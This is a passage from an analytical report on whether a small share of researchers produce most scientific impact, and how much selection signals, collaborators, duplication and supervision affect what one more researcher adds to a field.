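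Luck accounted for 82 percent of the variation in individual papers' log citations (the variance of log p was 0.93 and that of log Q was 0.21). But luck largely averages out over a career. If we combine the model's figures for Q and for the number of papers, the top tenth of these physicists should have about 33 percent of all citations. Luck in individual papers adds about one percentage point to that share. Among physicists with long careers, unequal citation totals therefore mostly reflect lasting differences between people, though the totals are far less unequal than 90/10.

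Those lasting differences don't necessarily reflect talent. Sinatra and colleagues note that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected a person's education or institution, and they found no simple explanation for why it varies. They studied only about 1 percent of the physicists in their database, all of whom had survived 20 years of competition for jobs and grants. The model is therefore of little use for choosing between newcomers.

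### Ability or copied citations?

In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) showed that a model without any differences in talent can produce a similar pattern. It works as follows:

1. A thousand scientists publish 25 equally good papers each, and the first citations go to papers at random.
2. Every six months, new articles copy citations from earlier ones. They are more likely to copy a citation if its author already has many citations. The probability is proportional to the logarithm of the author's total.
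3. One in ten citations goes to the scientist's own work instead.

After ten simulated years, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most-cited papers in over half of Simkin's simulations. If citations were completely random, the chance of this would be about 0.2 percent. Simkin also found a mistake in how Sinatra and colleagues had calculated the predictions of their purely random model. Correcting it made that model look less bad, although the Q-model still fit Simkin's simulated data better.

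Scientists do copy citations. A publisher's template for conference papers included an invented reference to show the correct format, and the nonexistent paper collected 400 citations. In earlier work, Simkin traced misprints from one reference list to another and estimated that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations.

But the simulation doesn't test Q's stability, which is the best evidence for Q. All 25 papers appear at the start, so we can't see whether a scientist's later papers would be cited more than their earlier ones. If fame drove citations, the later papers should be cited more, but in the physics data they weren't. The study of Howard Hughes investigators also found that a prestigious appointment raised citations to existing papers only slightly and briefly. Copying therefore probably explains only part of Q.

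Early citations predict later citations under either model. A funder who relies on early citations gets better research if Q is ability, but if Q is mostly fame, the funder gets research that other people will cite more.

Prizes give an independent check on citation rankings. Only six of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, were on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. That is 27 percent of the winners, compared with less than 1 percent of all mathematicians. A funder that relied on the list would therefore do far better than chance but still miss nearly three quarters of the winners, including Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

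### Luck and hot streaks

Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, applied the Q-model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. They calculated that luck accounted for a little over half of the variation in the log impact of individual works in every field. Among the sciences, luck's share ranged from 0.517 in theoretical computer science to 0.555 in astronomy and space science.

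The equivalent figure for the physicists was 0.82. The two studies used different data, and part of the gap may exist because people who last 20 years in physics vary less in ability than researchers in general. Luck's share therefore depends on how much ability varies within the group.

Q also depends heavily on the measure of impact, as the film results show. Janosov and colleagues measured a film's impact by its number of ratings on IMDb, a film website whose users probably watch more films from the 2000s than from the 1940s. Christopher Nolan had the highest Q of any director, 1,719. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca*, had a Q of 4.8, and Janosov and colleagues describe the film as a lucky draw in an otherwise modest career.

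They also checked whether people's positions in networks of collaborators could predict their biggest hits. Network position didn't help much for film directors, pop musicians or mathematicians. Some people became well connected before their biggest success and others only afterwards.

Q may also be less constant than the model assumes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. A scientist's two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as expected by chance. The best explanation was a "hot streak", a period in which a person's work is consistently better than usual.

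About 90 percent of scientists had at least one streak, and two thirds of those had only one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and could start at any point in a career. Papers written during a streak had more impact, but scientists didn't write more papers than usual. Because the start is random, a scientist's best paper can still appear anywhere in their career, as Sinatra and colleagues found.

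A brilliant recent record can therefore mislead a funder. A five-year grant awarded near the end of a streak would mostly pay for ordinary work. Liu and colleagues found that forecasts of a scientist's citations are systematically too high or too low when they ignore streaks. But scientists whose ordinary work was better also did better during their streaks, so a long record is still useful.

### Olympiad medals and reviewers' scores

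Some signs of later research productivity appear long before a person publishes anything. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Among participants from the same country and year, each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers and 4.3 percent more citations. A difference of 11 points, or one standard deviation, therefore corresponds to about 60 percent more citations.

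This is partly because higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. Only 22 percent of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, and each extra point scored raised the chance by about one percentage point. But among people with such a doctorate, medallists still did better than others. Gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes, though that ratio is uncertain because only about ten of the 4,710 participants won one.

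Participants from low-income countries later produced 34 percent fewer papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same scores. Agarwal and Gaule suggest several possible reasons, including worse universities at home and better-paid work outside mathematics. If opportunity is the main reason, a funder that looks only at publications will overlook some very able people.

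*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025), a follow-up covering all five of the main science Olympiads, reports that medallists, who number only about 1,000 a year, go on to win 10 percent of the world's most prestigious science prizes. Three in 100 gold medallists at the Mathematical Olympiad win a major prize, 60 times the rate for MIT graduates. However, most of these gold medallists don't win one, and people without medals win 90 percent of the prizes. The subject also matters, since the 2024 version of the paper counted 2,124 prizewinners, of whom none had competed in the biology Olympiad and only one in the chemistry Olympiad.

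Grant reviewers see much more than a contest score, including the proposed project. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared reviewers' scores with the results of more than 130,000 grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Grants with better scores tended to have better results, even among applicants with similar publication records, careers and institutions. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations.

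*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalyzed the same data, but only for the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent. It concluded that the scores were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones.

Both results can be right. If citations per grant are lognormal with a sigma of 1, a 15 percent drop per standard deviation implies a correlation of only about 0.16 between scores and log citations. A correlation that small is easy to detect in 130,000 grants but doesn't help much in choosing between two of them. The data also don't show how well reviewers reject bad applications, because rejected projects have no grant results to compare.

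### What researchers believe about themselves

Researchers may know things about their own prospects that don't appear in their records. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used this idea to estimate productivity without counting papers. In their simplest example, a researcher who expects to produce twice as much as a colleague from the same extra funding should be willing to give up twice as much salary for that funding.

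In a survey, 4,003 American professors at about 150 major research institutions considered a hypothetical offer of an extra $250,000 or $1 million in guaranteed research funding over five years, and gave the lowest salary at which they would accept it. Other questions offered less administrative work for a lower salary, or more work for a higher one. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for a dollar of funding.

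People may value extra funding for many reasons, so Bertolotti and colleagues modeled how professors weigh salary, research output and free time. The model also lets research depend more on money for some people, such as chemists, and more on time for others. It attributes the remaining differences in how professors value funding to productivity, meaning how much each expects to produce from a given amount of money and time.

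Within major fields, such as the natural sciences, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and with controls for other differences, the ratio was about 29. If productivity is lognormal and researchers have equal funding and time, we calculate that the top tenth would produce about 60 percent of the total in the first case and 51 percent in the second.

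Even these shares may be too high. Among the most productive researchers, the estimates followed a power law with an alpha between 2 and 3, which makes extreme values rarer than this lognormal does. If we use such a tail for the top fifth and keep the ratio of 52, the top tenth's share falls to between 38 and 47 percent.

Differences in productivity explained 46 percent of the variance in log output. The rest came from differences in funding, in research time, and in how much each person's work depended on those two resources.

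Bertolotti and colleagues then asked how much more the same professors could produce with the same total funding. When the model moved guaranteed funding and duties between people in the same major field, output rose by about 160 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from moving money rather than duties. Funding didn't become much more concentrated, so the gain came mostly from giving it to different people.

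A real funder would have trouble finding those people. Job title, age, gender and other observable features explained little of who had too much or too little funding. Researchers with more grants, papers and citations tended to have slightly more resources than was optimal in the model.

The largest weakness of these figures is that they rest on professors' beliefs and hypothetical choices. If some professors overrate their productivity and others underrate it, the differences between them could look larger than they are. Bertolotti and colleagues therefore treat both the spread in productivity and the gain from reallocation as plausible upper bounds. The estimates also can't separate lasting ability from accumulated advantages. Somewhat reassuringly, professors with higher estimates had published more, and citations in the sample were about as unequal as estimated productivity, with a ratio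 of 56.

### How much does an imperfect signal help?

Suppose output in a field is lognormal and the top tenth of researchers produce 90 percent of it, which requires a sigma of 2.56. A funder can't see future output, but it has a signal, such as a test score or an interview rating, whose correlation with the logarithm of output is 0.5. It picks the tenth of researchers with the highest signals.

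For each standard deviation that a person's signal is above average, the logarithm of their expected output rises by the correlation times sigma, here 0.5 × 2.56 = 1.28. Whatever the signal misses, including luck, multiplies everyone's expected output by the same factor, so it doesn't change anyone's share. Expected output is therefore also lognormal, with a sigma of 1.28 instead of 2.56. The earlier formula then gives a top share of 50 percent.

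With a correlation of 0.3, sigma is 0.77 and the chosen tenth produce about 30 percent. The table also shows a field in which the top tenth produce half of the output, which is their share of papers in most studies.

| Correlation between signal and log output | Chosen tenth's share in a 90/10 field | Chosen tenth's share if the true top tenth produce 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 10% | 10% |
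| 0.3 | 30% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 35% |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 90% | 50% |

In the 90/10 field of 100 people, with a correlation of 0.5, the ten people chosen produce 5 units each on average and the others about 0.56. The chosen ten are nine times as productive per person as the others, while the true top ten are 81 times as productive as everyone else. With a correlation of 0.3, the chosen ten are between four and five times as productive as the others.

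The funder gets half of the impact even though it usually finds only about three of the true top ten, because those three produce enough to make up for the other seven choices. The results would vary a lot between fields of this size, though, depending on whether the funder picks the one or two people who may produce much of the total.

A modest signal is therefore very useful in a 90/10 field and less useful in a more equal one. 80,000 Hours suggests that moving from the 80th to the 90th or 95th percentile could make someone's expected output several times higher. If the percentiles refer to a signal with a correlation of 0.5, expected output in a 90/10 field is 1.8 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 80th, and 2.8 times as high at the 95th. In a field where the top tenth produce half of the output, these ratios are only 1.3 and 1.7.

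We can use the Q-model's variances to estimate how closely citations to a physicist's early papers would track the logarithm of their expected career total. The correlation is about 0.33 after one paper, 0.56 after five and 0.70 after 20. But the model uses citations from the ten years after each paper, so a funder would have to wait a decade after the 20th paper to reach 0.70, and by then the researcher would no longer be a newcomer.

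A signal also predicts less well when everyone in the group has already passed a similar test. If a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with log output among all researchers, the correlation is only about 0.23 among those who scored in the top tenth on it, because their scores are so similar. This may be one reason why reviewers' scores poorly predict which funded grants will do best. A selective fellowship in AI safety would face the same difficulty when comparing its finalists, and to choose well between them it would need a different kind of evidence from what it used to shortlist them.

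## Do the leading researchers depend on the work of the rest?

Even if the top tenth of researchers in a field get 90 percent of the credit, the field may need the others. Take the field of 100 people in which the top ten produce 90 units of impact and the other ninety produce 10. Suppose the top ten rely on the others' data, software and help, and would produce 20 percent less without them. If the ninety left, the field would lose their 10 units and another 18 from the top ten. The total loss of 28 units is almost three times what the ninety get credit for.

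Sociologists have argued about this for decades. The Ortega hypothesis holds that scientific progress rests on a large number of modest contributions. It is named after the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who thought that experimental science owed much of its progress to mediocre people. The Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists. Citation studies mostly favour the Newton hypothesis, but they miss many of the ways researchers depend on each other.

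### Whom do leading scientists cite?

The best-known test is *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), by the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole. They took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. According to the blog Nintil, researchers in nine leading departments made up 21 percent of physicists but received 60 percent of the citations, and physicists with at least one honorary award made up 26 percent but received 70 percent. Nintil also reports that even papers of limited influence drew mostly on the work of a small elite.

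The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could progress just as fast with fewer scientists. They accepted that 15 to 20 percent of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite. But they thought that most of the scientists who did this work had many "functional equivalents", meaning other people who could have done the same work. In their example, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann would be hard to replace, but someone he had cited once would be much easier to replace.

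This argument shows that a field could lose any one of these people, but not that it could lose most of them. If any of five laboratories can make a measurement that Gell-Mann needs, no single laboratory is essential, but at least one has to exist.

A field that trained fewer researchers would also have to predict which applicants to turn away. According to Nintil, the Coles' proposal would have halved the number of physics PhDs, and the Coles believed that departments could recognise the applicants with high potential. We can estimate the loss with the same lognormal model as before. Suppose departments rejected the less promising half of their applicants, using a signal whose correlation with the logarithm of later output was 0.5. The field would lose 10 percent of its output if the top tenth produced 90 percent of it, and 26 percent if they produced half. With perfect foresight, the losses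 would be 0.5 and 10 percent. The Coles wanted the remaining scientists to have more resources, which might make up for some of the loss.

Stephen Cole later found evidence against their conclusion. In *Little science, big science revisited* (1985), Cole and Meyer studied new assistant professors of physics in the United States between 1963 and 1975, when hiring first rose sharply and then fell. The share who published something cited at least once in their first three years stayed about the same. If the extra people hired in the good years had been weaker, that share should have been lower in those years. Cole and Meyer concluded that the number of scientists who can contribute grows in proportion to the number who enter.

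A single citation is a low bar, though, so this doesn't show that the number of outstanding physicists grew in proportion. In the data Cole and Meyer used, 45 percent of the assistant professors hired between 1963 and 1965 received no citations over 11 years. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) note in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* that breakthroughs across science have not kept pace with the growth in the number of scientists. This could be because the additional scientists are less able or because the remaining problems are harder.

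Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran the largest test of the two hypotheses in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* They compared the citations of nearly 870,000 papers from 2003 with those of the papers they cited. If the Ortega hypothesis were right, highly cited papers and ordinary papers would cite medium-impact work equally often. Instead, in all four broad fields, the most-cited 1 percent of papers cited other top papers more often than ordinary papers did, and cited medium-impact work less often. The difference was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

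Perhaps authors cite papers that are already famous. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how many citations they would get. The results hardly changed. However, researchers publishing in 2003 would still have known which laboratories were famous. The pattern could also arise because papers on popular topics cite each other and all collect many citations.

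Bornmann and colleagues suggest that funders might concentrate their money on researchers who have already published high-impact papers, especially in the life and health sciences. But they also found that top papers cite a notable amount of medium-impact work, and they acknowledge that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it. If 25 of a paper's 30 references are to famous work and the other five are to obscure measurements, the percentages support the Newton hypothesis even though the paper also relies on those measurements.

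It can also be hard to recognise important work when it first appears. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) reports that highly cited papers often build on work that had few citations at the time. A funder who supported only researchers who were already prominent might have left some of that work unfunded.

### Help that citations miss

In 1986, MacRoberts and MacRoberts objected that reference lists leave out much of what influenced a paper. Suppose a paper combines the results of ten earlier ones, and everyone afterwards cites only that paper. It will look far more important than the ten, even though it could not exist without them. Nintil replies that complete reference lists might make citations even more unequal. For example, biologists constantly use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, without citing the paper that introduced it, and that paper already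 has a huge number of citations.

Scientists also copy citations from each other, as Simkin's work on misprints showed. Hoerman and Nowicke (1995), in *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, found the same habit in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis.

Many useful contributions are rarely cited. If a researcher reports that a method fails, and this saves 19 other groups from spending six months each on it, the field saves nine and a half years of work. But those groups will mostly write papers about something else and have no reason to cite the report. Technicians who build equipment and colleagues who comment on drafts usually get at most a line in the acknowledgments.

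Reviewing is another example. Suppose that the top tenth of researchers write half of a field's papers, every paper needs three reviews, and everyone does an equal share of the reviewing. If only the top tenth remained, there would be half as many papers but a tenth as many reviewers, so each would review five times as many papers.

The need to train future leading researchers is a weaker argument for keeping everyone else. The Coles pointed out that 69 percent of the members of the US National Academy of Sciences and 80 percent of American Nobel laureates had doctorates from nine universities. But these figures don't show where they learned science before their doctorates.

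Leading researchers depend most clearly on the members of their own laboratories. Zhang and colleagues found that larger research groups explain much of the productivity advantage of elite American universities. Many members of those groups will never become leading researchers, but their professors would publish much less without them.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

We would learn more from experiments that removed scientists from a field at random than from citations. Nobody can run such experiments, but economists have studied what happens when a leading scientist dies unexpectedly.

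Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They followed the stars' coauthors at US medical schools, an average of 47 per star, and compared them with similar scientists whose star coauthors were still alive. They counted each coauthor's papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

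After a star died, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover. For 47 coauthors, that is about the same loss as two to four of them no longer publishing. A star's own papers therefore understate the star's contribution.

The coauthors' output seems to fall mainly because they no longer have the star's ideas. Those who worked on the most similar topics lost about 12 percent of their output, while those at the same institution as the star lost no more than those elsewhere. Coauthors of stars with ties to the government's grant review panels didn't lose more than others, which suggests that the stars didn't matter mainly because they could get grants for their friends. The losses were larger when the star's work was highly cited, so the death of an ordinary coauthor would probably have a smaller effect.

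Other scientists may benefit from a star's death, however. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares 3,076 small research areas in which one of 452 leading life scientists had worked before dying with 31,142 similar areas whose stars were still alive. After the death, the star's former collaborators published 21 percent fewer papers in the area, but everyone else published 9 percent more. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so within five years the increase fully made up for the drop in their output.

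The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1 percent of the medical literature rose by 38 percent, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't rise. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the area before. They worked on its main questions in new ways and drew on different earlier research.

This suggests that stars crowd out other researchers while they are alive. They probably don't do this by blocking grants or papers, since only three of the 452 stars had recently served on grant review panels and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

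These results don't show that a field is better off without its stars. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so the newcomers made up for the drop in the collaborators' output but not necessarily for the loss of the star's. The newcomers also moved in from other areas, which may have lost good work. The life sciences consist of many small, fairly separate research areas, so the effect could be different in mathematics, where teams are very small, or in particle physics, where they are enormous.

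### The scientists whom Nazi Germany dismissed

The death of a star researcher mostly shows how much other people depend on the star. To learn how much researchers depend on less exceptional colleagues, we need a case in which a wider range of people left. This happened in Germany after April 1933, when the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. Within two years, German universities lost about 14 percent of their physicists, 13 percent of their chemists and 18 percent of their mathematicians.

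*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) used records from all 33 German universities between 1925 and 1938 to study how the dismissal of scientists affected the colleagues who stayed. Some departments lost many people and others lost none. Scientists who stayed in departments with many dismissals were just as productive afterwards as those in other departments, even though the dismissed scientists were often among the best in their fields.

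When a scientist lost a coauthor of average quality, however, their productivity fell by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. It fell further when the coauthor was better. The effect appeared only if the two had written something together in the previous four years, so part of it may have come from no longer writing papers together. But Waldinger also found signs that coauthors had helped each other in other ways.

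This is some of the best evidence for the Ortega hypothesis, because it shows that losing even an average coauthor can hurt a researcher's work. But an average coauthor in German physics at that time was still an accomplished scientist, and the study doesn't show how much the very best physicists depended on such people. Waldinger also cites later work by Oettl, who found that scientists' output fell a lot when a particularly productive coauthor died, and also when a particularly *helpful* one did. The help a scientist gives to others hardly shows up in their own citation count.

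Universities struggled to replace the scientists they lost. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 percent of human capital, meaning the scientists and their skills, reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted. Losing 10 percent of physical capital reduced output by 0.05, and it later recovered. Germany lost more than the world did, however, because some dismissed scientists continued their research abroad.

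### Would someone else have made the discovery?

A field might lose less without one of its leading researchers if a rival were close behind. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, as Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did at calculus. Even Gell-Mann, the Coles' example of someone hard to replace, is a less clear case, because he and George Zweig independently proposed quarks in 1964.

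Suppose a discovery brings 0.45 units of benefit a year for 20 years, or 9 units in total. If a rival would have made it two years later, the discoverer gets credit for 9 units but adds only 0.9.

This can greatly change how unequal a field looks. Suppose each of the top ten researchers in the 90/10 field of 100 people is two years ahead of a rival, while nobody else would have done the work of the other ninety. The top ten then add 0.9 units each, and the others still add 0.11 each, so the top ten's share of the total added falls from 90 percent to 47 percent. If instead the top ten are irreplaceable and someone else would have done nine tenths of the others' work, the top ten's share rises to 99 percent.

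I don't know of evidence that settles which of these is closer to the truth. Important problems attract many rivals, so the most famous discoveries may be among the easiest to replace. But exceptional researchers may choose problems that nobody else has noticed, or solve them decades before anyone else could. The studies of deaths also suggest that the people who take over from a star may do different work, rather than the same work a little later.

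Simultaneous discoveries are also hard to count, because a group that learns another has beaten it to a result may never publish its own. Binghamton University reports that the usual citation-based measures of how much a paper changed its field are unreliable for such discoveries. Researchers there have developed an alternative that uses a map of about 55 million papers and patents, showing what each one built on and what it inspired.

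A research group can be useful even if a rival solves the problem first. If two groups each have an independent 50 percent chance of solving a problem this year, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The second group adds 25 percentage points to that chance, even if the first ends up with all the credit.

### Who gets the credit in a team?

People's contributions are even harder to separate when they work on the same project. Martin and colleagues found that the average paper in the *Physical Review* had little more than one author a century ago and about four by the end of the 2000s. Suppose a leader and two assistants complete a project worth 9 units. If one of them quit, the field's loss would depend on what the project needs.

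| What the project needs | Loss if the leader quits | Loss if one assistant quits | Loss if both assistants quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Any two of the three | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| The leader and at least one assistant | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If we divide the credit equally, everyone gets 3 units in all three cases, so we can't tell from the shares who is essential. We also can't simply credit each person with what the project would lose without them, because in the first row those losses add up to 27 units for a project worth 9.

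The last row resembles the Coles' picture of science. The leader produces nothing without an assistant but needs only one, so either assistant could leave without any loss, which makes only the leader appear to matter. One compromise is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which the three could have joined. It gives the leader 6 units and each assistant 1.5. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but a third assistant would add nothing, and someone deciding whether to hire one should still look at that.

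The same problem affects the finding by Ioannidis and colleagues that the 1 percent of scientists who published every year helped write 87 percent of the most highly cited papers. If those papers have about ten authors each, almost all probably also have at least one author from the other 99 percent.

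## How much does one more researcher add to a field?

How much a newcomer adds to a field depends partly on how they came to join, whose time they need and what everyone else is working on. The claim that 10 percent of researchers produce 90 percent of the impact describes only what the people already in a field produce, so even if it is true, it doesn't follow that most newcomers hardly matter.

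### A newcomer drawn at random

Suppose a newcomer joins the field in which the top ten of 100 researchers produce 9 units of impact each and the others produce 0.11 each. If the newcomer has the same chances as everyone already there and doesn't affect anyone else's work, they have a one-in-ten chance of adding 9 units and a nine-in-ten chance of adding 0.11. On average they add 1 unit, which is the field's mean.

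Inequality doesn't change this average. If everyone in the field produced 1 unit, a newcomer would also add 1. Inequality only makes the result less certain. Ten random newcomers to the 90/10 field add 10 units on average, but there is a 35 percent chance that none of them is good enough for the top tenth, in which case they add only 1.1 units in total.

The median newcomer adds far less than the mean, about a ninth of it in this example and about a twenty-seventh if output is lognormal. The mean is still the right guide for a funder who pays for many people, because the funder gets the total of what they produce. It is also right for someone who has no idea how they would compare with others in the field. The median is right only for someone who has good reason to expect to be near the middle of the field.

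A newcomer who is certain to end up in the lower nine tenths adds 0.11 units, a ninth of the mean. If the top tenth produced only half of the impact, the same person would add 0.56 units. So the 90/10 claim matters a great deal to people who know they won't be in the top tenth, and hardly at all to people who know nothing about their prospects. Most people are somewhere in between, because early results and other signals are imperfect predictors of later output.

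### If the ablest people join first

Newcomers may differ from the people already in the field. If the most able or most interested people join early, later entrants will tend to be weaker.

Suppose the potential output of the people who might join a field follows a 90/10 lognormal distribution. They join in order of some measure, such as exam results, highest first, and this measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of output. Once a tenth of them have joined, the members' average output is five times the average for the whole pool. The next person to join has an expected output of 2.3 times the pool's average, or 45 percent of the members' average. If the field then doubles in size, its total output rises by 34 percent.

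Something like this may have happened to American research as a whole. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017. Over the same period, the number of researchers grew about sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent.

Nobody tested the ability of researchers in 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred it from earnings. They used a national survey of graduates to find scientists and engineers whose main activity was research or development. People who moved from research to other work earned less than researchers who stayed. If the people most likely to move are those who almost chose other work instead of research, this suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu put this pattern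 and the growing spread of researchers' earnings into a model of who goes to college and who then becomes a researcher.

Most of the estimated decline came from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who became researchers fell, which slightly raised the average.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much the extra researchers added. If research had grown only as fast as the labour force, there would have been about 2.6 researchers in 2017 for every one in 1960, presumably with the same average ability. Instead there were six, whose average ability was about half as high, so total ability was about 3.1 times its 1960 level. The extra 3.4 researchers therefore added only about as much ability as half an average 1960 researcher, or about 15 percent of one each. The published shares are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent.

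This all assumes that earnings are a reasonable guide to ability, and in Shockley's laboratories pay differed much less than output. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study of Denmark, where the average IQ of new PhD students fell substantially after a policy change in 2002 increased their numbers. In a later appendix, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report that American scientists and engineers from a more recent generation scored lower on an aptitude test than those from an earlier one, while other workers' scores didn't change in this way.

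They also found that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 42 percent fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. But the later group had less experience in any given year. They may also have needed to learn more before they could contribute, so they could be just as able and still produce less early in their careers.

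Self-selection offers a partial explanation for the fall in research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort has risen sharply across many industries while productivity per researcher has fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. If so, a newcomer today adds less than an equally able person did fifty years ago.

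The latest summary of Ekerdt and Wu's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, concludes that adjusting for researchers' ability halves the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues also tried to adjust for ability, by dividing research spending by the average wage of male graduates. Ekerdt and Wu object that this doesn't remove the effect of falling ability, because average wages also fall when less able people join.

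Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* complements Bloom's evidence for the broader claim, but Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes that claim. The figure of 18 refers to percentage growth. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors to a chip as the previous one did, so a chip researcher today may add less to the growth rate than earlier researchers did, but far more transistors.

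A young field may not follow the national pattern. Its first members are often people who happened to hear about it, and they may not be the most able. If the field later offers better pay and more secure jobs, the next hundred people could be more able than the first hundred.

### Researchers who do the same work

Even a newcomer who is as good as everyone else adds less than the average if they repeat what others are doing. The economist Charles Jones, who worked on the study with Bloom, calls this "stepping on toes". In his models, a field's output is proportional to research effort raised to the power lambda, and a lambda below 1 means some of that effort overlaps.

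One more researcher then adds lambda times the average researcher's output. If lambda is 0.75, a random newcomer to the field of 100 people adds 0.75 units instead of 1, and a newcomer from the bottom 90 percent adds 0.08. Doubling the number of researchers raises the field's output by 68 percent.

Duplication can reduce what another researcher adds even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose 100 researchers each have an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem this year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent, an average of 0.63 percentage points per researcher. The 101st researcher raises that chance by only 0.37 points, because someone else will probably solve it anyway. With 300 researchers already at work, one more adds 0.05 points.

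Ekerdt and Wu point out that, because of self-selection, average ability falls when researchers become a larger *share* of the workforce, while duplication increases with their *number*. If the population and a field both double, the field can keep the same standards, but its members will duplicate each other's work more often.

The remedies differ too. If later recruits are weaker, a field needs to find better people, perhaps in countries or disciplines where it hasn't looked. If researchers duplicate too much of each other's work, the field could get more from the same people by steering them towards neglected problems.

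Lambda could also be above 1, at least in a very small field. A group of five biologists with no statistician may gain more from hiring one than it does from any of its current members. Some duplication is also useful, because a second group can find a mistake in the first group's result.

### The cost of supervision

Newcomers also take up other people's time, and in a 90/10 field the best researchers' time is very valuable. Suppose each newcomer needs two hours a week from a top-tenth researcher, or 5 percent of a 40-hour week. If that researcher would otherwise have produced 9 units, the field loses 0.45 units, almost half of what an average researcher produces.

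| Newcomer | Own output | Cost of supervision | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 1 | 0.45 | +0.55 |
| Certain to be in the top tenth | 9 | 0.45 | +8.55 |
| Certain to be in the lower nine tenths | 0.11 | 0.45 | −0.34 |

A random newcomer is still worth having. But someone from the lower nine tenths makes the field worse off if they need more than about half an hour a week of a top researcher's time. If the top tenth produced only half of the impact, they would produce 5 units each, supervision would reduce the supervisor's output by 0.25 units, and the same newcomer would add a net 0.31 units.

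This makes ordinary newcomers look worse than they probably are. If the units are produced each year and the newcomer needs supervision only in the first year, even someone from the lower nine tenths makes up for the output lost to supervision after about four years. Also, no one can be sure in advance who will end up in the lower nine tenths. If supervision takes 5 percent of a top researcher's time, a newcomer is worth supervising if they have at least a 4 percent chance of reaching the top tenth.

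Supervisors also benefit from having students. Zhang and colleagues found that larger groups help professors publish more, so many supervisors probably gain more than they lose. If a newcomer takes up two hours of a supervisor's week, raising the supervisor's output by 5 percent is enough to make up for it.

The choice of supervisor also matters. The field loses less than 0.01 units when someone in the lower nine tenths spends two hours a week supervising. If that person can teach the basics almost as well, the top researchers can save their time for advice only they can give. This is especially useful in a field such as AI safety, where experienced supervisors are scarce.

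### When only the best result counts

So far, this report has treated a field's impact as the sum of what its members produce, but sometimes only the best result matters. If 600 researchers each design a treatment for the same disease and doctors use only the best one, the other 599 treatments add nothing, however good they are.

It may seem that a field like this needs only a few brilliant people. But if nobody knows who they are, a larger field has more chances of including them. Under a power law, we can expect N researchers to produce N times x^(−alpha) results that are better than x times the minimum. The typical best result is the x at which this number equals 1, which is

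N^(1/alpha)

Doubling the number of researchers makes the best result 1.94 times as good when alpha is 1.05, as in a 90/10 field, but only 1.26 times as good when alpha is 3.

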